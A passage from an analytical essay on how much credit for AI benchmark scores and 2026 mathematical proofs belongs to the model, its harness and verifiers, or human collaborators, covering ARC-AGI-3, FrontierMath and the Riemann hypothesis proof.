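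Rejecting four out of five correct proofs is a sensible policy in a search with hundreds of candidates. A rejected proof stays in the pool and can come back in a better version, whereas a wrong proof that passes ends the search. Drawing many samples therefore raises coverage and also allows the system to use a very strict check. When the team accepted proofs with 14 favourable judgements out of 16, the share of incorrect proofs that passed rose to 17%.

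Repeating a check catches fewer errors than independent judgements would, because every copy of the model can share the same mistaken belief. If 16 judgements were independent and each missed a certain error half the time, all 16 would miss it about once in 65,000 cases. But of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted in this experiment, two fell short of full marks from the jury. One had a minor gap. The other was worthless because an explicit counterexample refuted its answer, yet all three versions of the model had given it full marks eight times out of eight. Huang and Yang suggest that running their verifier a few more times would very likely catch a critical error it had missed, but that works only for oversights.

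In the contest itself, the strict panel judged all six problems correctly. It accepted a proof for each of the four problems that earned full marks and rejected every proof for the other two, for which the system submitted its best attempts. The average scores were less reliable. Both the internal verifier and the outside jury put the total at about 32 points instead of 30 because they gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. Graders from several companies can evidently make the same mistakes.

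A high score is evidence that a model can judge proofs as well as write them if it checks its own work without outside information, but not if Lean or a person selects the proofs. NVIDIA's system falls in between, since closely related models marked one another's work. About 57% of the 414,890 examples used to train the SFT version were assessments of proofs, so the developers had deliberately taught it to verify proofs.

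The submitted answers don't show which kind of checking took place. Sequoia Capital credits OpenAI's model with "surprising self-awareness" for admitting that it couldn't solve Problem 6. If the model decided this by itself, that is good evidence of judgement, and few earlier models could reliably recognise when they had failed. The credit for that judgement should go to a separate program if it discarded a hundred bad proofs and returned a blank.

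### What developers need to disclose

The table compares what four developers have said about their runs. The entries for Xiaohongshu rest on the company's statements.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2025 | Xiaohongshu, 2026 | NVIDIA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who marked the proofs | Three former medallists | IMO coordinators | The IMO's process | IMO graders |
| Attempts per problem | No figure | Several in parallel, no figure | No figure | 384, then 192 per round |
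| How the system chose | No details | It combined several solutions | A harness evaluated proofs, and people could not choose | Average of 48 judgements by its own models |
| Computing used | No figure | No figure | No figure | About 4,785 GPU-hours |

The number of attempts has to include discarded drafts, revisions and restarts, since each is another chance to succeed. Developers should also say whether the checker was the same model as the solver, a related model, a different one or a formal tool, and how often it accepts wrong proofs and rejects correct ones. Without those error rates, readers can't judge how much of the result is due to the solver and how much to the checker. Developers should report hints, example solutions and special training too, because people choose them with the contest in mind.

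Even NVIDIA's report does not establish how often the system would reach gold. The system entered the contest once and cleared the threshold by one point. Repeating a run of this size is expensive, but a few complete reruns on the same problems would show how much luck contributed. It would also help if companies had to register a system before seeing the problems and the organisers published every registered score, so that a team with a bad result could not quietly withdraw.

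## One model in several harnesses, and several models in one harness

An olympiad score depends on both the model and its harness, so a single score can't show how much each contributed. Researchers can measure the harness's effect by running one model in several harnesses, and the model's effect by running several models in one harness. In either experiment, any change in the score beyond chance comes from the part they changed. The results may not generalize, because the first experiment tests harnesses with only one model and the second ranks models in only one harness.

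### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

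The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between actions. In the Standard harness, it keeps the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarizes the conversation when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
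|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the fairest single figure for the harness's effect at full effort is about 36 points. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting ($17,000 to $23,000, against $26,000 to $50,000). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. If the model writes no hidden reasoning at that setting, most of the gain there must come from how the adapter handles the conversation history. The Standard score drops from "none" to "low",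 which is a reason not to read much into any single row.

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness the "apples-to-apples" comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve each game. The model has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do. If each company supplied its own memory-management software, that software could cause a gap between two models' scores.

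Before Astra came out, OpenAI had objected to this approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argues that the official harness made its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT with reasoning retained. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

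ARC Prize wants to know which model does best with written notes alone, while OpenAI wants to know how well its model plays under the conditions it was built for. Giving every model the same interface answers ARC Prize's question, but it handicaps a model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning.

The adapter gives the model back its own earlier work. It contains no search loop, extra verifier or facts about the games. The 36 points therefore depend on the adapter, but the ideas behind them came from the model.

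ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize says people should read the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. Changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra within the Standard harness added 54.9 points, and changing the harness and the effort setting added the other 37.2.

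### Three scaffolds and the models inside them

Each task in the earlier ARC benchmarks shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on the first version of the benchmark by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and testing each one on the example pairs. With ARC Prize's baseline prompt, GPT-4o alone scored 9% on the public tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones.

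The example pairs gave Greenblatt a ready-made but imperfect verifier, since a program can fit every example and still get the new grid wrong. His accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. ARC Prize was unimpressed by this growth because any brute-force search produces a similar curve. It says that brute force can solve at least half of the benchmark's tasks without AI, and that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task.

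Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a more selective system for the harder second version. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how it works:

1. Three models propose up to 29 answers. GPT-5.2 supplies 21 of them, Gemini 3 supplies seven and Claude Opus 4.5 supplies one. Some work from text, some from a picture of the grids, and some by writing a program. If the first eight answers largely agree, the system skips the rest.
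2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the proposed answers together with the reasoning behind them, and picks a first and second choice.
3. The system adds up the judges' choices and submits the two grids with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolding, because eight of the 29 answers came from other companies' models and the system cost about 20 times as much. (Land blames failed calls to OpenAI's servers for part of the bill, and his own run on the public tasks cost $19.69 per task.) But spending alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of the model, scored only 54.2% at $15.72 per task.

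In Land's records of the public run, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. For seven of those, the judges chose a correct answer that a majority vote would have missed, and for one more, a judge combined parts of several wrong answers. A majority vote over the same answers would have solved 120, or about 72%. Most of the system's score came from having many varied answers, and the elaborate judging added about five percentage points. At least one of the proposed answers was right for 144 grids, so better judging could have added more. The obvious missing control is GPT-5.2 alone, sampled until it costs as much as the full system, with a majority vote. Land explains that he could not afford a full set of ablations because each complete run costs about $2,400.

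Google's AI co-mathematician gives a similar comparison in mathematics. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe it as a harness that uses standard commercial models without special training. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with the user and divides the work among parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Reviewing agents criticize the results.

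The co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% in Epoch's standard harness. But that harness caps the number of tokens, and the co-mathematician's agents can also call Gemini Deep Think, which spends longer on a problem. The 29-point gain therefore reflects both the way the agents are organized and the extra computing. More reviewing doesn't always help, either. Zheng and colleagues report that the writing and reviewing agents sometimes never agree, and that the argument gets worse with every round.

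### Five models in one harness

Epoch AI ran the opposite experiment. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models the same 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. The conjectures come from the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, chose those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

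Every model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of work. The harness gave each model a command line, a text editor, Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It also let the model keep notes and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

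Two successes are too few to rank the models. If all five were equally good and each conjecture had been solved by just one of them, by luck, there would be a one in five chance that the same model solved both. The repeat attempts are much better evidence. Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models each tried both conjectures once and solved neither. On those two problems, at least, the difference in results clearly came from the model.

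Astra reportedly solved five of the 68 conjectures across all of Epoch's attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that five is not a benchmark score, because the budgets and the agent's configuration varied. Every solution of the three conjectures not solved in the benchmark run cost more than $300, so the larger budget alone may explain them. But the larger budget did not guarantee success, since Epoch's 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

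The harness also undercharged Astra. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high, and Astra could spend almost twice the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores and removed a third solution that had actually cost $405. They couldn't correct for the effect on Astra's behaviour, since it paced its work by a budget display that overstated how much money was left.

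A fixed harness can also understate every model's ability. To earn credit, a model must write its argument in Lean, which can be harder than finding the argument. Epoch AI cites the unit distance problem, where an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A score of zero in this harness therefore doesn't show that a model had no good ideas. It was also possible to solve more of the conjectures than Astra's 3%. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

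### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Noam Brown's prediction that better models will make today's scaffolds unnecessary has some support from people who build them. Land expects the gap between a system like his and the best single model to narrow, and he reports that models released after he submitted his entry had already begun to close it at a fraction of the cost.

The table lists the comparisons by date. The last column shows how much of the gap between the plain score and 100% the scaffolding closed.

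| Model and benchmark | Plain | Scaffolded | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% or 9% | 43% | 38 or 34 | 40% or 37% |
| GPT-5.2 with two other models, ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 72.9% | 20 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra at max effort, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 | 96% |

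The table shows no steady decline, although its benchmarks and scaffolds differ too much to establish a trend. The answer also depends on the measure. Greenblatt's method multiplied GPT-4o's score by at least four, while the adapter multiplied Astra's by only 1.6. But a model that already scores 62.7% can't gain more than that, because 1.6 times its score is about 100%. Multiples are bound to shrink as plain scores rise, even if the scaffolding is just as useful.

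The best evidence that elaborate scaffolding matters less comes from another Epoch AI benchmark. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski 2026), three models attempted 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, again in Lean. A minimal harness gave them a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed the remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 of the same conjectures at a similar cost per solution. It used an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs, models that ranked those proofs, and AlphaProof to fill the gaps.

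The minimal harness did much better, but the models also differed. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about three months older than Claude Opus 4.8. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the minimal harness would show how much of the difference came from the model. In a better-controlled test on 100 of the conjectures, Adamczewski gave the same models either a library of papers or a more complex agent with memory and helpers, and neither made a difference to their scores.

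Other results suggest the same conclusion. In a competition for ARC-AGI-3 programs, ARC Prize (2026) found that the best run of one winning entry had all of the entry's extra machinery turned off. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, the automatically designed scaffolds lost to majority voting.

A newer model can also outperform an older one that has more scaffolding. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of Tier 4 in Epoch's standard harness, compared with the co-mathematician's 48% on the earlier version. This shows that a better model can raise scores more than a given scaffold does, but not that scaffolding is becoming unnecessary, as people often conclude from such results. Testing whether the scaffold now helps less would require running Claude Fable 5 inside the co-mathematician.

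Astra, however, is the newest model in the table and has one of the largest gains, at 36 points. Some scaffolding could plausibly become more important over time, because a company that trains a model to work with retained reasoning and summaries may make it both better in that harness and more dependent on it. Scaffolding that made up for weak reasoning would then gradually disappear, as Brown expects, while the software that manages a model's memory would become almost part of the model.

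Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% on the official leaderboard to 99.95% in the developers' own harness. This source is less reliable because the developers ran the test themselves and have a harness to promote, so the claim needs an independent check on the hidden games.

### What a full grid would show

Each of these experiments fills one row or one column of a grid in which several models each run in several harnesses. In a complete grid, the score of model i in harness j breaks down as

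score(i, j) = overall average + model effect(i) + harness effect(j) + interaction(i, j) + chance.

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all the harnesses lies above or below the overall average. The harness effect is the same difference for a harness, averaged across all the models. The interaction is the remaining difference that arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. Researchers need repeated runs to distinguish the interaction from chance.

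ARC-AGI-3 scores are available for three of the four combinations of two models and two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, while Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% there and 98.6% in the adapter. If the adapter added as many points for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 7.8 + 35.9 = 43.7% in it. OpenAI's test on the public games suggests a lower figure. Adding the 25-point gain from that test would give about 33%, and multiplying by the same factor as in the test would give about 22%. On either estimate, the adapter added more points for Astra, the stronger model. These estimates are rough because the public and hidden games differ and OpenAI's harness may not match ARC Prize's adapter exactly.

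In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6) and three open harnesses (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode). They also tested each model on its own, with one response per attempt and no tools. On each of five benchmarks with checkable answers, all three harnesses lowered Qwen's score, while ZeroClaw raised Gemma's. OpenClaw raised Kimi's score on one benchmark and lowered it on another. The system view predicts these reversals, and they make any general claim about the value of "the harness" doubtful. However, the models are much weaker than Astra, and the harnesses ran with their default settings.

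A total score can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. On 198 science questions, Qwen with each harness correctly answered 8 to 13 that it had missed on its own, but missed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly. Qwen alone answered 159 correctly, and the four set-ups together answered 175. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a sign that the harnesses complement one another. However, some of the 16 extra answers may come from having four attempts instead of one, and four attempts by Qwen alone would have been a useful control. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's harness, but only four were the same.

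A grid for the strongest models should include a minimal harness, each company's own harness and at least one elaborate system such as the co-mathematician. It should also include older models, because testing a claim about shrinking gains requires running old and new models in the same harnesses. Reporting results for each problem, as well as totals, would show which problems a model solves in one harness but not in another.

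Running five models in three harnesses on FrontierMath Erdős, with three repeats, would cost up to about $918,000, since one run can cost up to $20,400 per model. Most combinations would also score zero, and those results couldn't be used to measure the harness's effect. The conjectures about integer sequences would be a better test because current models solve between a fifth and a half of them, so a harness could raise or lower the score.

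## Who found the proofs of 2026: model, mathematician or checker

Researchers can rerun a benchmark with a different model or harness, but nobody has published such a test for the famous proofs of 2026. Most of the evidence about who found them therefore comes from the people and companies involved.

In each case it helps to ask who chose the problem and the approach, who supplied the decisive idea, what scaffolding was used, who checked the result, and what has not been disclosed.

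### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. That is, for every ε > 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A counterexample needs a fixed δ > 0 and arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. One of OpenAI's models found a counterexample in May 2026.

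A scoring program like AlphaEvolve's could not have settled this question by itself, because it can count the pairs in one arrangement but not in infinitely many. The result needed a proof, which the model found without Lean, according to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. Mathematicians then wrote an exposition of the argument. Cainelli and colleagues call this "digestion", and it makes a proof easier to trust and use. But an exposition of a finished argument can't show how the model found it.

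OpenAI has not released the full text of the model's reasoning, which might show what approaches the model abandoned and whether anyone redirected it. If Bubeck's account is right, no evaluator steered the model during the run, so it deserves more credit for the decisive idea than the language models in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve do.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University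 had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic but worked on the problem in a personal capacity.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown that several related fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. They built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years, and Buckmaster stressed that no language model had proposed it. OpenAI's approach is harder to trace without knowing whether its agents drew on papers from the same programme.

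The two teams also argued over recognition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster alleged Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI's proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community checked the proof with verifiers they had built, and it passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question. The official problem statement allows an outside force in a proof of breakdown, but a breakdown without one would reveal more about the equations. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that Understanding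 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Mehta gives the number as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Two of the manuscripts concern the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros except a well-understood set have real part exactly 1/2. Norton explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that OpenAI's manuscripts claim a weaker result, an upper limit on the real part of every zero, which is 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in the other. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said in October that he believed the 11/12 proof was correct, but he and other mathematicians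 were still reviewing it.

Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of the techniques used in this work, and people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable. OpenAI says the work on the zeta function departed from its standard procedure. That could mean more human guidance, more computing or a different way of selecting results, and each would change how much credit the model deserves. For the whole collection, the model's success rate depends on how many problems it attempted, including those that produced no manuscript.

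### What Alpöge's note credits to each side

On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. To see what he credits to Claude, it helps to restate the hypothesis in terms of primes. Let Λ(n), the von Mangoldt function, be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant C and every X ≥ 2,

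|Λ(1) + Λ(2) + … + Λ(X) − X| ≤ C · √X · (log X)².

The sum on the left counts primes and their powers with logarithmic weights, so the hypothesis limits how far the primes can deviate from their expected distribution.

Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked with function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers and an analogous hypothesis holds. In simplified form, his method limits how many solutions an equation can have:

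1. Construct a non-zero polynomial of degree D that has a zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for each of those zeros to have multiplicity at least m, which means that it counts at least m times. The polynomial x³, for example, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 0.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros counted with multiplicity, so the equation has at most D/m solutions.

If D = 1,000 and m = 20, there can be at most 50 solutions. Step 2 is the hard one, because mathematicians use derivatives to establish multiplicity, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

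thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combining two ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem, and that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". The ideas from the simpler problem then "led us to examine chaining theta lifts". A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. In the proof, each lift in the chain imitates multiplicity.

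In the note, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, about √X lifts for a von Mangoldt sum of length X. He expects this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says it was one of tens of such moments. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

Press accounts disagree about who found the chain. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude, while Hindustan Times credits Alpöge and says Claude worked out the chain's length. The quoted passages don't fully support either version. They credit Alpöge with the general direction and Claude with the length, but say "us" about the decision to try a chain. If that decision was the decisive idea, the note doesn't show whose it was.

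It is also hard to judge how difficult the suggestion about length was. Alpöge follows it with "what else could it be?", which may mean that √X was a natural choice once they had the chain. The hypothesis itself limits the error to about √X, apart from logarithmic factors. But an answer can look obvious only in hindsight, and the other moments he mentions may have mattered more.

### How reliable the account is

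This account of the division of labour comes from Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He published it the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment or to make him available.

His interests conflict. Anthropic benefits if the public credits Claude, but as a mathematician who had wanted to solve the problem since his student days, he also had reason to claim the proof for himself. His generosity towards Claude is therefore some evidence that its contribution was large. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had compared the note with the original conversations.

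Claude also helped produce the evidence about its own contribution. It compiled the note's timeline, and Alpöge drew on a machine-written summary to describe the parts Claude had worked out. He says in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in those parts and that his description "might make zero sense". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he acknowledged limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms.

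Alpöge wrote in the note that he had produced more than 250,000 pages of explanation. Several newspapers repeated the figure, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said it was a joke. This doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason to be careful with details that only the note supports.

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not name the version of Claude. The published accounts also give no figures for the computing used, the failed attempts or the hours Alpöge spent. They don't describe the harness, so "Claude" may mean one model in a conversation or many agents working in parallel.

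### An earlier attempt and a rival's idea

In a roughly comparable attempt over the summer, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis and guided its work. Anthropic says Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but found another result about the zeta function along the way. That result, from an unreleased version of the model, raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line.

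Claude failed with a different guide and succeeded with Alpöge, which supports crediting him, but the guide was not the only difference between the attempts. Alpöge may have used a newer model or more computing, and by November there was also new mathematics to draw on.

Some of that new mathematics may have come from a model built by OpenAI, a rival company. The note's timeline begins on 6 October with an entry called "Stepanov determinant", which thezvi identifies as an OpenAI announcement. Alpöge writes that one of the ideas he combined was "already new and shocking", but it isn't clear from the quoted passages whether he means the determinant.

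OpenAI announced its weaker result on the zeta function on the same day. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". This suggests that much work remained after October, although surprise is only a rough measure of how far apart two results are.

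### What the checkers certified

The evidence that the proof is correct is much better than the evidence about who found it. The library has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement of "full confidence" in it, with the endorsement of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement, which says the proof met four conditions:

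- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The theorem in the library is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent comparison tools confirmed this.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

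Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The generalized hypothesis extends it to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that describe primes in regular sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified this generalization separately and found that the library's five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The result does not cover the much wider class of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern. Alpöge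 says he expects to prove a further extension "with more time".

On the day of the announcement, a physics graduate student claimed to have found a fatal flaw in the proof, and he or she repeated the claim after the joint statement. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that, according to experts, the proof has held up.

The length of the library is a poor measure of how much Claude contributed. Alpöge has described the code as "full of garbage", and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. So most of the original lines were probably unnecessary.

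### Whether Lean also guided the search

AlphaEvolve's evaluator steers the search by scoring every candidate. The outside checkers in the Riemann case, by contrast, examined a finished proof. They established that it was correct, but Alpöge and Claude would have found the same argument without them.

Lean may also have helped earlier, while Alpöge and Claude were still working. It can check an individual lemma before the main theorem has a proof, so a model can safely build on the lemmas it accepts. Unlike AlphaEvolve's evaluator, Lean doesn't score how promising a lemma is, so someone still has to decide which lemmas are worth proving. The note suggests that Alpöge made some of those decisions and Claude made others.

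The last entry in the timeline, for 16 November, reads "GRH" (the generalized Riemann hypothesis), and Alpöge released the library four days later. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of that theorem. At that rate, 17 million lines would take more than 14 days.

One explanation is that Claude began writing Lean well before 16 November, in which case Lean could have exposed mistakes while the argument was still being developed. But Claude may also have worked faster this time, perhaps by using more computing power or reusing earlier code. The timeline entry could also record when the Lean proof was completed rather than when the argument was discovered. Dated files from the run would show which of these happened.

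Anthropic disclosed more about its work on Fermat's Last Theorem. People gave only occasional high-level guidance, and Claude's agents used Prove2Me, an outside tool that helps them choose the next step. Claude was translating a known proof, so the same setup might not have worked for Riemann. But the project shows that Anthropic already had scaffolding that could produce a library of this size.

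### Credit for a proof that its author does not fully understand

Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised Alessandro Masullo, who wrote a rival manuscript of more than 900 pages without AI. The manuscript still has gaps.

Persiflage (2026), another number theorist, disagrees. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he argues that Conrad's standard comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it, and he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In Persiflage's view, Alpöge "discovered" the proof in a more literal sense and is not claiming traditional intellectual credit for it. It is as if he had taken it off a shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book.

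The comparison may give Alpöge too little credit. A library that contains every possible book contains far more false proofs than true ones, so the achievement is finding the right book. Persiflage later accepted a reader's criticism that the image suggests a lack of agency, and said he did not know how to judge what Alpöge had done. He also can't tell how much of Alpöge's record with AI comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing. One way to find out would be to give other number theorists the same model and budget.

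Conrad's objection is about understanding, which matters more to who deserves recognition than to who caused the proof. If Alpöge's direction was necessary, he helped cause the proof even if he cannot explain every step. A mathematician who explains the proof later will deserve recognition for the explanation, despite playing no part in finding the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explanation of the methods.

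The Clay Mathematics Institute will also require more than a Lean check before it considers awarding the $1 million. Under its rules, the proof must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. According to an automated Japanese news summary, the institute later moved it to a list of "active" problems. That report needs confirmation, because it also attributes the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019.

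Alpöge has promised a readable account. If he published a qualifying paper in January 2027, the institute could not consider a prize before January 2029. A prize would recognize a person's achievement, but it would not establish how much of the argument came from Alpöge.

### When the source of an idea is in dispute

A dispute in biology shows why the origin of an idea can matter even when everyone accepts the result. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

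The implications depend on whether and how the findings reached Claude. If they were in the prompt or other material available during the run, the problem setup contained part of the answer. If they were in the training data, Claude may have retrieved the result rather than discovered it. If they stayed in separate conversations that had no effect on the run, Claude may have reached the result independently. Laboratory tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because the enzymes behave the same way in each case.

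Mathematics has the same problem, because a Lean proof does not record where its ideas came from. A log of the final session would show their origin only if people also knew what the model had learned or read before the session.

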